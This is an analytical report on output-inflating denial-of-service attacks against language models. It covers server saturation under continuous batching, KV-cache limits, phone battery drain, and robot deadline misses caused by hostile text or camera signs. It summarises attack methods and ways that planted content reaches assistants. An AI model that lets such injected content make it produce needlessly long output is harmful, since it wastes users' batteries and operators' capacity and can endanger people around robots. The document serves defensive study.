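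Li and colleagues ran another test on stronger hardware, eight Huawei Ascend 910B chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. The server ran a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model with Huawei's MindIE serving software, which took requests in order of arrival. Hostile prompts again arrived at ten a minute. Even with a filter that stopped repetitive outputs, the service collapsed after only several tens of them. The researchers describe no ordinary traffic in either experiment, so neither has an attacker share to put into the load formula.

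The paper claims that throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal and that latency rose up to 100-fold. Its introduction attributes these figures to a private server with 16 Ascend chips, a setup that doesn't match either of the experiments described in detail, and gives five hostile requests a minute as an example of the rate. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Li and colleagues gave the rate as five to ten a minute and specified that throughput was measured in tokens and latency as the time to first token.

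The meaning of the 1% figure depends on which tokens the researchers counted. If they measured the speed of a single request, the server as a whole may have produced as many tokens as before, since a hundred requests sharing the hardware equally would each run at 1% of full speed. If they counted all the server's tokens, including those in the hostile outputs, the hardware must have almost stopped producing text. Users would find the service close to unusable in both cases, but an operator would need different remedies.

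The harm from ten extra requests a minute also depends on the size of the service. In the small chatbot example, ordinary users need about 1,600 of the 2,000 tokens the hardware can generate each second. Ten extra requests a minute, each with a 4,020-token answer, would add 670 tokens a second and overload the hardware. On a service that answers a billion messages a day, the same requests would increase the total work by about 0.03%.

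## When does modern serving software protect other users?

Commercial chatbots rarely make one user wait for another's answer to finish, because their servers generate many answers at the same time. This prevents most of the queueing delay that a long request would cause, but only while the server has enough memory for every running request and can keep up with the total work.

### How continuous batching works

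Early language-model servers also grouped requests, but in fixed batches, and admitted no new requests until the whole batch had finished (*LLMRunner*, 2026). Suppose three users need 200 tokens each and a fourth needs 4,000. The three short answers are ready after 200 steps, and their places in the batch stay empty for the remaining 3,800 steps while other users wait. Orca, a serving system from 2022, solved this by choosing which requests to process at every step. This method, called continuous batching, is used by all modern serving systems, according to *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026).

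vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, repeats the following cycle, which *vLLM V1 Scheduling and Memory Management* (2025) describes in detail:

1. The scheduler goes through the running requests, oldest first, and finds memory for each one's next token.
2. If there is capacity left, it admits waiting requests in order of arrival and starts processing their prompts.
3. The GPU runs the model once for the whole batch, which typically adds one token to every answer in progress.
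4. Finished requests leave and release their memory, so others can take their places in the next cycle.

A very long prompt could still delay every user in step 3, so the scheduler splits it into chunks and processes them over several cycles. *Tangram* (2026) notes that this limits how long other users wait for their first token.

On such a server, a hostile request that generates 4,000 tokens holds one slot for 4,000 steps. If there are 16 slots, the other 15 can complete 300 ordinary answers of 200 tokens in the same time, so the attack uses a sixteenth of the server's capacity. A server that handled one request at a time would complete no ordinary answers until the hostile request finished.

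In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), Wang, Fan and colleagues at Zhejiang University (not the group behind *DRAINCODE*) estimate that when memory is plentiful, a hostile request delays another user's first token by at most about that request's prefill time divided by the number of slots. With a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 slots, the delay is at most about 6 milliseconds, however long the hostile output becomes.

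### Equal sharing as a rough model

Queueing theory offers a simple idealisation of such a server, in which all the requests present share its capacity equally. If requests arrive at random, one that would take time S on an empty server takes on average

T = S / (1 − ρ)

In the one-at-a-time example, ordinary requests needed ten seconds each, and an attack raised utilisation from 0.4 to 0.78. The average time to a complete answer rose 15-fold, from 13 seconds to 200. If requests share the server equally instead, the average rises 2.7-fold, from 16.7 seconds to 45.5. Sharing is slightly slower before the attack because each request shares the server with requests that arrive after it.

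The formula has no squared term, so it makes no difference whether the extra work comes from many short requests or a few very long ones. The attacker's own requests are also delayed in proportion to their length, and one that is 20 times as long as normal takes about 15 minutes. But sharing doesn't add capacity, so the server still reaches its limit when 7.9% of requests are hostile.

A real GPU with spare capacity does better than the formula predicts, because an extra request in a half-empty batch barely slows the others. Close to saturation, it does worse, because the formula leaves out memory.

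### Small delays on a server with room to spare

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on other users with Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, running on vLLM on a single NVIDIA L40S GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They kept 16 requests running at once and attacked with LoopLLM, one of several published methods for lengthening outputs. With 50–75% of the requests hostile, ordinary users' time to first token rose by only 3–5.7%, and their time per output token by about 7%. (An earlier version of the paper gives 3–5.7% as the increase in total latency but also describes it as a change from 7 to 8 seconds, which would be 14%.)

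The first-token wait rose only slightly, partly because of the test's design. The server could run 16 requests at once and never had more than 16, so none had to wait for a slot. On a busy service with the same limit, hostile requests holding 12 slots would leave four for everyone else. The experiment shows that long requests hardly slow the ordinary ones running beside them, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary requests the service could still accept.

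The remaining slowdown comes from limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can read its memory. Each decode step reads the cached results (the KV cache) of every running request, so long hostile outputs give the GPU more to read before anyone gets the next token. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by timing individual GPU operations. Attention, which reads the KV cache, took longer during the attack, while operations limited by arithmetic took the same time as before.

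This slowdown can exceed 7%. In the researchers' main experiment, the Engorgio prompts did not change the wait for the first token on Qwen3-8B, but they raised the time per output token from 35 milliseconds to 48. At those rates, a 201-token answer takes nearly 10 seconds instead of about 7. A provider that monitored only the first-token wait would miss the slowdown.

### How many long requests fill a GPU

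The size of the KV cache follows from a model's published dimensions. Qwen, the team at Alibaba that makes the model, lists 36 layers for Qwen3-8B. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, and each head stores two vectors (a key and a value) of 128 numbers for every token. A number takes 2 bytes in the standard format, so one token needs

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

A request that reaches 32,768 tokens, including its prompt, therefore takes up about 4.8 gigabytes.

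Wang and colleagues let vLLM use 90% of the card's memory, or 43.2 gigabytes. The model has about 8.2 billion weights, which take up 16.4 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. That leaves at most 26.8 gigabytes for the cache, enough for about 180,000 tokens. The cache can therefore hold five requests of 32,768 tokens at once, or around 450 ordinary requests of 400 tokens each.

This also explains why the 16 requests in the first experiment did so little harm. Even if each had grown to 8,000 tokens, together they would have filled only about 70% of the cache.

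Memory use can rise much faster than total work, because a longer request needs more memory and also holds it for longer. Suppose the card serves four ordinary requests a second, each with a 200-token answer at 50 milliseconds per token, and that this is 40% of what it can handle. On average 40 requests are running, each halfway through its answer, so together they hold about 4,000 tokens of output. (Prompts would add to this, but they are left out here to keep the arithmetic simple.) The table compares two attacks that add the same total work, assuming that the time per token stays the same:

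| | Utilisation | Average output held in the cache (tokens) | Share of the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.40 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 5% of answers are 20 times as long | 0.78 | 83,800 | 46% |
| 0.5% of answers are 191 times as long | 0.78 | 733,600 | 400% |

In the last case, the work would need four times the cache's capacity, so the server saturates even though it has enough computing power for all of it. The middle row shows a 21-fold increase, the same as for the average squared processing time on the one-at-a-time server. With continuous batching, waiting time no longer depends on the square of the processing time, but memory use does.

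### What happens when the cache is full

vLLM can't know how long an answer will be, so it doesn't reserve memory for future tokens. It hands out memory in small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, as the answers grow. In normal use this lets many more requests run together than if each one reserved space for the longest answer it might give. It also means that the server can admit more requests than it will later have room for.

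When a running request needs another block and none is free, vLLM interrupts the request it admitted most recently, frees that request's memory and returns the request to the front of the waiting queue. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* guide explains that the current version later recomputes the lost results by default, whereas older versions usually copied them to the computer's main memory and back. To recompute them, the GPU has to process the prompt and all the text generated so far again before the answer can continue. AMD's *ATOM scheduling & KV cache guide* states that ATOM's scheduler also interrupts the last running request when no blocks are free.

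Interrupting the newest request makes sense in normal use because that request usually has the least work to lose. During an attack, however, it can favour the attacker. A hostile request that has been running for several minutes is older than most ordinary requests, so the software is more likely to interrupt the ordinary ones, and their users see the text stop partway through an answer.

New arrivals also have to wait. If vLLM interrupts a request in a cycle, it admits no waiting requests in that cycle. Otherwise it takes waiting requests in order and stops at the first one that doesn't fit, even if smaller ones behind it would. Short requests can then be stuck in the queue while the GPU has spare computing power, the same kind of blocking that continuous batching was meant to prevent.

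Recomputing a short chat answer takes little time, because the GPU processes all its tokens in parallel. Recomputing a legitimate reasoning request that has already produced tens of thousands of tokens takes much longer, because part of the computation grows with the square of the length. Wang and colleagues note that the server can sometimes reuse part of the old cache, so their estimate of the recomputation time is an upper limit.

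### Some older attacks also reach saturation

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues sent ordinary requests at random intervals to three open models, each on one L40S GPU with vLLM 0.11.2. They compared three published attacks with a new one of their own, designed to push the server to saturation and hold it there. These are the average first-token waits for ordinary users, in seconds:

| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
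|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Saturation attack (stronger version) | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

The paper's abstract states that attacks on output length are "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems. The table supports this for Engorgio but not for the others. ExtendAttack, which also lengthens outputs, raised the wait on the DeepSeek model from 0.08 seconds to 13.29, or about 166-fold. The weaker version of the researchers' own attack raised it to only 5.31 seconds.

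Engorgio may not be a fair test of whether continuous batching can cope with long outputs, because its prompts may not have produced them. On Qwen3-8B, each Engorgio request used about a seventh of the resources of an ExtendAttack request, which suggests that the outputs were fairly short. This fits the *ReasoningBomb* finding that Engorgio prompts have little effect on newer models.

The server interrupted requests in the harmful cases but not in the harmless ones. It never interrupted a request under Engorgio, but it did so between 89 and 3,414 times in the tests of LoopLLM and ExtendAttack. In the first experiment, with 16 requests in the system, LoopLLM hardly affected the wait for the first token on Qwen3-8B. In the main experiment, it raised the average wait on the same model 12-fold, and the server interrupted requests 1,104 times.

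Averages also don't show how unevenly the delay is spread across users. When LoopLLM attacked the DeepSeek model, 99% of ordinary requests received their first token within 0.56 seconds, but the average wait was 1.07 seconds. The slowest 1% must therefore have waited more than 50 seconds on average. A typical user would not have noticed the attack, but the few who waited that long would probably have given up.

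The saturation attack did the most damage to Gemma3-12B, where the average first-token wait rose about 800-fold, to 104.5 seconds. On Qwen3-8B the average was lower, but the slowest 1% of users waited nearly seven minutes or more. The largest increase in the time per output token was 5.6-fold, also on Qwen3-8B. Even a simpler version that only kept requesting long outputs caused serious delays, raising the average first-token wait on Qwen3-8B to 3.6 seconds.

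### Different software, models and hardware

SGLang, another open-source serving program, reserves memory for each request it admits, enough for up to 4,096 tokens of future output. This should make interruptions less common, but the server runs out of unreserved memory sooner. A card with room for 180,000 tokens would be fully reserved after about 44 requests with long output limits, even if the answers were short.

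The older attacks did much more damage to one model, Gemma3-12B, on SGLang. Its average first-token wait reached 201 seconds under Engorgio, which had no effect on that model with vLLM, and 267 seconds under LoopLLM, compared with 212 under the researchers' own attack. However, their SGLang table has no attack-free baseline, and all four attacks produced waits of roughly three to four and a half minutes on this model, so the server may already have been close to its limit. Engorgio again had no visible effect on the other two models.

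Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, was almost unaffected on vLLM. The average wait for its first token was 127 milliseconds under the saturation attack and 144 without it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a limit of 8,192 tokens per request and to the model's tendency to end its answers early.

More memory helps too. The researchers split one copy of a model across two, four and eight GPUs and repeated the attack at the same strength. With eight GPUs, it no longer had a meaningful effect. The arithmetic for Qwen3-8B shows why the benefit is so large. Eight cards still need to hold only one set of weights, so eight times the memory leaves about twelve times as much space for the cache:

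| L40S GPUs sharing one copy of Qwen3-8B | Space for the KV cache (GB) | Requests of 32,768 tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 14 |
| 4 | 156.4 | 32 |
| 8 | 329.2 | 68 |

An attacker could still fill the larger cache by sending proportionally more requests, and the provider would have to pay for the extra GPUs whether or not anyone attacked.

### Why simpler servers did so much worse

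The other servers that slowed severely lacked at least one of the conditions that protect ordinary users, so their slowdowns are consistent with these results. The simulated server in *ReasoningBomb* handled one request at a time, so every long answer delayed the requests behind it. Continuous batching would have removed much of that delay, but it would not have restored all the lost throughput, because hostile requests would still have used up to 64% of the computing time.

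The small server that Li and colleagues attacked was probably too weak even for ordinary traffic, a problem that changing the order of requests cannot fix. It slowed down almost as much with a limit of 1,024 tokens per output as with no limit.

Their larger server, with eight Huawei chips, collapsed after several tens of hostile prompts, and the same memory calculation gives a similar number. A Llama model with 70 billion weights has 80 layers and otherwise the same cache dimensions as Qwen3-8B, so a request of 32,768 tokens uses about 10.7 gigabytes. If the software used 90% of the server's 512 gigabytes, about 30 such requests would fill the space left after loading the weights. Li and colleagues don't state the output cap for this test, so the match may be a coincidence, but a full cache would explain the collapse.

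Dong and colleagues' test on rented servers is harder to interpret without knowing the serving software. They found that requests waited a long time to start but then ran at nearly normal speed. This could also happen on a server with continuous batching if hostile requests held most of its slots and it still had enough memory for the requests it had admitted.

### What large fleets may do differently

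A large chatbot runs many copies of its model, and a load balancer divides the requests among them. vLLM's guide recommends separate copies where isolating batches of requests from each other is useful. If hostile requests saturate one copy, users on the others are unaffected. But each copy has a smaller cache than one shared copy would. Eight L40S cards with separate copies of Qwen3-8B could hold 40 requests of 32,768 tokens in total, compared with 68 if they shared one copy, and five such requests would fill any single card.

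Newer software can also use memory outside the GPU. Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues (2026) describe one such feature in *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM*. Since version 0.22, vLLM can keep evicted cache data in main memory, on disk or on another server, and reload it instead of recomputing it. It can also transfer data from an overloaded server to one with free capacity. They tested the feature on long conversations with a newer Qwen model on two H100 GPUs. Beyond about 64 conversations, throughput fell sharply without the extra memory. Beyond 128, storing data on disk more than doubled throughput compared with the alternatives.

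These were ordinary conversations, and most of the benefit came from not reprocessing old text when a user returned. During an attack, the feature could reduce the computation lost to interruptions and help the provider move work elsewhere. It wouldn't remove the limit on how many long requests can run at once, because a GPU still needs a request's cached data in its memory while it generates the answer. Some newer models raise that limit by storing less data per token, for example by keeping data only for recent text in some layers.

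Providers may also limit how much each customer can run at once, or divide capacity among customers instead of serving requests strictly in order of arrival. Outsiders usually can't see which of these measures a commercial service uses, or how much spare memory it keeps.

Wang and colleagues worked with an industry partner to observe two copies of a 235-billion-weight Qwen-based model in a production service, each running on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs. The cache was never more than 63% full, even in the busiest of three periods. The service therefore had spare memory under those loads, but they didn't attack it, so the measurements don't show how many hostile requests it could have absorbed.

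## How fast can inflated queries drain a battery?

When a phone runs its own language model, extra output uses up the owner's battery. Phone makers state battery capacity in milliamp-hours (mAh). To get watt-hours, multiply by the voltage (about 3.85 volts for a typical phone) and divide by 1,000. A 4,000 mAh battery therefore holds about 15.4 Wh, or 55,440 joules. The share of a charge that one answer uses is

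share = (energy to read the prompt + energy per token × output tokens) ÷ battery energy

Suppose the phone uses 0.3 joules per generated token and almost no energy to read the prompt. An answer of 201 tokens then takes 60 joules, or 0.11% of a full charge. If a hostile input makes the answer 20 times longer, it takes 1,206 joules, or 2.2%. A full battery is enough for about 920 ordinary answers but only 46 inflated ones.

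A phone draws roughly the same power for a long answer as for a short one, but for longer. At 6 watts, a 15.4 Wh battery lasts about two and a half hours of continuous generation, whether the tokens go into many short answers or a few long ones. An attack that only lengthens output therefore can't empty the battery much sooner, but it lets the attacker keep the phone busy for that time with far fewer queries.

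### Energy per token on phones and small boards

In *MNN-AECS*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran 20 ordinary chatbot conversations on each of three phones, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. They used 6% of the battery on a Xiaomi 15 Pro, 16% on a Huawei Mate 40 Pro and 25% on an iPhone 12. The paper states that the conversations took less than 15 minutes, but dividing its energy figures by its power figures gives about 10, 20 and 22 minutes. At those rates, continuous use would empty the batteries in about 2.7, 2.0 and 1.5 hours.

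The next table gives the energy per generated token, in joules, for models of different sizes. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured the Pixel in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* The Pixel values are their average generation energy divided by the average number of tokens. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) measured the last three devices in *LLM Inference at the Edge*. The Hailo-10H is a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed for neural networks, attached to a Raspberry Pi 5 board.

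| Device and processor | Under 1 billion weights | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi 15 Pro, CPU | – | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Pixel 8 Pro, GPU | 0.28–0.34 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.71 | – |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra, GPU | – | – | 0.15 | – | – |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H, NPU | – | – | 0.27 | – | – |
| Laptop with RTX 4050, GPU | – | – | 0.30 | – | – |

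The phones date from 2023 and 2024 and the models from 2024, so newer combinations may use less energy. On any one phone, larger models generally use more energy per token, but the software affects energy use about as much as model size does. On the Mate 40 Pro, Huang and colleagues ran the same 1.5-billion-weight model with three programs. It used 0.86 joules per token with the open-source llama.cpp, 0.40 with Alibaba's MNN, and 0.30 with their own version of MNN, which uses fewer processor cores.

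The rows also cover different equipment. The Samsung figure comes from the phone's battery sensor with the screen off, while the laptop figure covers only the graphics processor. The Hailo figure is probably too low. Tummalapalli and colleagues report an average of 1.87 watts for the whole system but list its idle power as about 3.5 watts. If the board drew at least its idle power, each token took at least 0.5 joules.

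An NPU doesn't necessarily save energy. In *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU* (2026), a phone running a Llama model drew more power on average with its NPU than on its CPU. Generating one token at a time gives the NPU many small jobs, and starting each one adds overhead. The NPU can still use less energy in total if it finishes sooner.

### When reading the prompt costs more than answering

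The effect of an inflated answer also depends on how efficiently the phone processes the prompt. Huang and colleagues found that on the Xiaomi's CPU, generating the answer used 16 to 26 times as much energy as processing the prompt. Hu and colleagues report that on the Pixel 8 Pro, each prompt token used three to six times as much energy as each output token with the Llama and Qwen models, but with Gemma, each output token used more.

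For a typical open-ended question, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model used 154 joules to read about 50 tokens and 156 joules to write 272. If an attack made that answer 20 times as long at the same energy per token, total energy use would be only about 10.5 times as high, because reading the question would still take 154 joules. Gemma used 24 joules to read and 381 to write, so the same attack would multiply its total by about 19.

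Slow prefill would also let an attacker waste energy just by sending a long text. The Qwen measurements suggest about 2.7 joules per prompt token, so a 2,000-token web page would use roughly 5,500 joules, a tenth of the 15.4 Wh battery's capacity. The phone would take about 25 minutes to process the page. Few people would use an assistant that slow, and the Xiaomi results show that phones can process prompts much faster.

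### How many long answers fit in one charge

Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on an iPhone 16 Pro's graphics processor and had it write the same 819-token essay 20 times, with a one-second pause after each. The battery fell from 100% to 95%, so each essay used about 0.25% of the charge, and a full battery would last for about 400 essays.

Reading the prompt took less than half a second, compared with an average of 32 seconds for writing, so almost all of the drain should grow with the length of the answer:

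| Length of each answer | Tokens | Answers per charge | Range from rounding | Approximate time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 819 | 400 | 333–500 | 32 seconds |
| 10 times longer | 8,190 | 40 | 33–50 | 6 minutes |
| 30 times longer | 24,570 | 13 | 11–17 | 17 minutes |

The range comes from reading the battery level in whole percentages. If the phone rounds each reading to the nearest percentage point, a displayed drop of 5 points can mean a true drop of 4 to 6 points. The range would be wider if the software reported the level in larger steps. A longer test would be more precise, since a one-point error matters much less after a drop of 50 points.

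The lower rows are extrapolations. The researchers limited the KV cache to 2,048 tokens, so an 8,190-token answer would need a larger cache or a model that discards its earliest text as it generates more. Energy per token could also change during a very long answer, because attention takes more work and the phone slows down as it heats up.

In every row, the phone's battery lasts a little under four hours. Laptops can drain faster. In the same study, a laptop lost 12% of its charge in less than six minutes while producing 20 answers of 1,789 tokens. At that rate it would be empty in about three quarters of an hour, although the paper estimates two to three hours.

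### A phone drained by a translation model

The best-known battery test of a compute-inflating attack is in *LLMEffiChecker*, by Feng, Han and colleagues (2022), later extended with material from 2024. They made very small changes to ordinary inputs, such as adding a character or replacing a word, so that a model would keep generating past its usual stopping point. Some of their methods needed access to the model's internals, while others used only its responses.

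The tests covered nine public models. Six were translators, including a version of Google's T5, a text model from 2019. The others were FLAN-T5, LaMini-GPT and CodeGen, which writes program code. All nine were small and old compared with current chat models. According to the abstract, changing a single character or token raised average energy use by 344% to 3,616%, or to between 4.4 and 37 times the normal amount. The introduction gives somewhat lower maximums for the same kind of change, and elsewhere gives a range of 207% to 11,172%. The increases varied so much between models that no single percentage summarises the results well.

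The effect was much weaker on a commercial chat model. With 500 inputs to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the three methods that needed no access to the model's internals increased average output length by 26%, 91% and 177%.

The researchers installed T5 on a Samsung Galaxy S9+, a 2018 phone with a 3,500 mAh battery. They took a 29-word English sentence and made a copy with a small change that resembled a typing error. Processing the altered sentence 300 times used 30% of the charge, while processing the original 300 times used less than 1%. The claim of more than 30 times the normal drain comes from this comparison.

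At 3.85 volts, 30% of that battery's charge is about 14,600 joules, or 49 joules per run. The original sentence used less than 1.6 joules per run. The exact ratio between the two is unknown because the original sentence's total drain was smaller than one step of the battery meter.

Output length alone also does not easily explain a ratio that high. The researchers list an output limit of 300 tokens for two common versions of T5, and a translation of the original sentence would need perhaps 40, so an output that ran to the limit would be only seven or eight times as long. In their laboratory tests on T5, changes of this type raised energy use about threefold on average.

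One possible explanation is that the phone's software did not keep a KV cache. The model would then have to reprocess all the earlier text for every new token, and energy would grow much faster than length. The screen and other parts of the phone would also have used more energy during the longer run. Feng and colleagues don't report output lengths or running times for the phone, so the cause remains unclear. The test is good evidence that a hostile input can drain a phone, but the factor of 30 shouldn't be applied to phones with modern software.

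### Attacks that leave the amount of output unchanged

An attacker who tampers with the training of an image-recognition network (sponge poisoning) can at most eliminate the energy savings a chip gets from skipping multiplications by zero.

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023), Wang, Huang and colleagues tested sponge poisoning on two small image networks, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3. They assumed a company outsources training, checks the finished network only for accuracy, and then ships it to users' phones.

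On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip, processing a long series of images used 16% of the battery's charge with the clean version of MobileNetV3 and 17% to 21% with the tampered versions. The largest relative increase, from 16% to 21%, is 31%, but it could be anywhere from 18% to 47% because the battery level is rounded. On the older Snapdragon 845, the researchers found no clear effect.

Even the increase on the newer chip is uncertain. The phone also recorded its current and voltage. During the main part of the test, average power was 12% higher with the most strongly tampered network than with the clean one, but the test finished 9% sooner, so it used only about 2% more energy. If the true increase was 31%, a battery that would normally last ten hours with the network running constantly would last about seven and a half. Making a language model write 20 times as much can use far more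 extra energy per query.

There is less evidence about wearable devices. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) tampered with networks that recognise a person's activity from motion sensors, and reported higher energy use. But they measured it on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and some readings were close to zero, so the results can't be used to predict how much sooner a watch would run out of power.

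### How hostile text could reach a private device

Strangers can send text to somebody else's phone, even though they usually can't type a prompt into it. An assistant on the phone might summarise a message, a web page that the owner opens, or an email attachment.

Hostile text drains the battery only if the model runs on the device. According to Huang and colleagues, Apple Intelligence handles simple tasks on the phone with a model of 3 billion weights and sends the rest to servers. If the assistant passes the hostile text to a server, the provider pays for most of the extra energy.

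How often the attack must run depends on the length of the output. Suppose an assistant normally summarises a message in 50 tokens, on a phone with a 15.4 Wh battery that generates 20 tokens a second at 0.3 joules each:

| Output from one message | Share of the charge | Running time | Messages to use half the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (normal) | 0.03% | 2.5 seconds | 1,850 |
| 1,000 tokens (20 times longer) | 0.5% | 50 seconds | 92 |
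| 8,192 tokens (a possible output cap) | 4.4% | 7 minutes | 11 |

One hostile message is a nuisance at most. To drain the battery, an attacker would need many messages, or one planted text that the assistant processes repeatedly. For instance, an assistant might summarise a whole conversation again whenever somebody replies, or check the same web page every hour. An agent might retry a task each time it hits the output cap.

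Generation still takes about 77 minutes to use half the charge, and the owner may notice before then. *EnerInfer* (2026) cites an average reading speed of 4.8 tokens a second, at which an 8,192-token answer would take almost half an hour to read. Most people would stop a visible answer long before it ended. They are less likely to notice hidden reasoning or a summary the assistant prepares in the background, although phone operating systems restrict how much work apps can do there.

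### What a convincing test would need

No published test appears to have used hostile content to drain the battery of a phone running a current language model. Feng and colleagues drained a real phone's battery, but they did it by feeding a sentence directly to an old translation model. The newer phone studies measure ordinary use.

The closest modern evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who reworded harmless prompts and measured the energy used on a Pixel 8 Pro. On a set of yes-or-no questions, prompts that asked the Qwen model to draw on its existing knowledge produced answers averaging 192 tokens, compared with 56 for the plain versions. The energy used to generate answers rose from 26 joules to 105, but total energy rose by only 38% because reading the prompt took about 170 joules in both cases. Wording alone can therefore make a small model on a phone use more energy, but these results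 don't show how much an attacker could increase energy use.

A convincing test would use a recent phone running its assistant's normal model and software, with the usual output caps and background limits in place. The hostile text would have to arrive as a message, web page or document. Researchers would also give the assistant ordinary text for the same task, and compare how often it processed each text, how much it wrote and how much energy it used. They would have to run the test long enough for a reliable battery reading, or use a more precise measurement.

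Better instruments exist for some phones. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) describes a tool that reads energy counters in Qualcomm chips and gives separate figures for the CPU, GPU and NPU. iPhone apps can't read the power use of individual components, and the Apple developer tool that Huang and colleagues used gives only relative values. Measuring an iPhone's energy use in joules would therefore probably require an external power meter.

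## What happens when a device must answer on time?

A chatbot's answer is still usable a minute late, but a robot that takes an extra minute to decide whether to stop may hit something first, even if it decides correctly. Engineers give time-sensitive tasks a deadline, the latest time at which a result is still good enough to act on. Depending on the task, a late result may be dangerous, useless or just less valuable.

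### Deadlines and slack

Slack is the time left over when a result arrives before its deadline. For a language model, the time needed is roughly

answer time = time to first token + output tokens ÷ tokens per second

Suppose a delivery robot asks a language model what to do next and needs an answer within 5 seconds. The model takes half a second to produce its first token and then generates 20 tokens a second, so an ordinary 40-token decision takes 2.5 seconds. If a hostile input makes the output 20 times longer, the decision takes 40.5 seconds. A much weaker attack would also work, because any output longer than 90 tokens, or 2.25 times the normal length, misses the deadline.

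Gu and colleagues give this threshold in a general form. An attack that makes one stage of a system A times slower causes a missed deadline if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Here D is the deadline, T is the normal total time and f is the share of T that the stage normally takes. In the example, D/T is 2 and f is 0.8, so the threshold is again 2.25. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on camera software whose mild form raised total processing time by 9% to 47% without making the software miss any 33-millisecond deadlines. A stronger form raised processing time up to 13.5-fold and made the software miss every deadline.

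Robots that react directly to what their cameras see have much less time. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports that one such robot takes about 50 milliseconds to capture and read out an image, 62 to compute a movement and 15 to start moving. If this robot had to react within 200 milliseconds, its model could take only 2.2 times as long as usual. However, the model always computes a movement in ten steps, so hostile text can't make its output longer. A general-purpose model that plans what a robot does next is more exposed. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), such models take seconds per decision, so the robot acts on old images even without an attack.

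A robot can hide some delay by planning several movements ahead. The model in *DynamicVLA* (2026) plans 20 at a time, and computing them normally takes as long as carrying out about 6. When the researchers added delay, performance held steady until the computation took as long as about 10 movements, a slowdown of about 1.7 times. At that point, the first 10 movements of each new plan are out of date when it arrives, and the other 10 must last until the next plan. With more delay, the robot has to pause between plans, and it succeeded less often.

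### How heat adds to the delay

Phones have no fan, so when the processor gets too hot, the operating system slows it down, which is called thermal throttling. According to *EnerInfer*, the back of a phone running a language model at full speed can pass 42°C, the limit for comfort, after 100 seconds and 45°C after 200. Most ordinary answers end well before that, but an inflated one may not. The extra tokens heat the phone, which then generates each token more slowly, so the answer takes even longer. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) add that a hot processor leaks more current, which wastes more power.

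The phone stops slowing down once it sheds heat as fast as it produces it. Tummalapalli and colleagues also recorded how fast four devices generated text in their 20-essay test. The iPhone 16 Pro started at 40.5 tokens a second, averaged about 25 from the third essay on and ended at 23.7. The essays were all the same length, so a single answer growing longer can't explain the drop.

| Device | Fastest run (tokens/s) | Sustained speed (tokens/s) | Fall | Time for 200 tokens | Time for 4,000 tokens |
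|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 41.5% | 8 seconds | 2.8 minutes |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 15% | 19 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| Laptop with RTX 4050 | 138.9 | 131.7 | 5% | 1.5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 6.9 | under 1% | 29 seconds | 9.6 minutes |

The last two columns use the sustained speed and leave out the time to read the prompt.

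The Galaxy finished all 20 runs, but only with settings chosen to keep it cool. The researchers kept the screen off, limited how much text the model could handle and made the phone process the prompt in small pieces. In earlier runs without these restrictions, Android had forced the graphics processor down to its minimum frequency. Splitting the prompt also made the phone take 91 seconds to read 258 tokens, so it would have missed almost any deadline before it began to answer.

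The laptop and the Raspberry Pi showed no throttling. The Pi is slow, but its speed hardly varies, so a designer can work out in advance how many tokens it can generate before a deadline. Throttling can also be mild at first. In *ThermE* (2026), a small computer chip running the larger Qwen3 8B at 48°C generated tokens only 7% more slowly during the first 20 to 25 minutes.

On the iPhone, a 201-token answer takes about 5 seconds when the phone is cool. At the speeds in the test, an answer 20 times as long (4,020 tokens) would take about 140 seconds, or 28 times the wait. It would take about 99 seconds if the phone never slowed down.

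Heat also leaves less spare time for every later answer. If the delivery robot's processor lost 41.5% of its speed, the robot would miss its deadline at about 53 tokens instead of 90. That is only 1.3 times the normal length, so even a slightly wordy answer to an ordinary question could be late.

The slowdown can outlast the attack by a few minutes. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a phone that had slowed while training a model regained 95% of its lost speed within six minutes of stopping. Long use can also cause problems that have little to do with temperature. In *HybridInfer* (2026), a phone's graphics software failed repeatedly during sustained use and on long prompts, sometimes when the phone was cool.

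### Hostile signs in front of a robot's camera

*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) studies robots that send camera images to a vision-language model, which can read text in a picture. Without touching the robot or its software, an attacker can place a readable sign in the camera's view, with wording that makes the model reason for longer than the decision requires.

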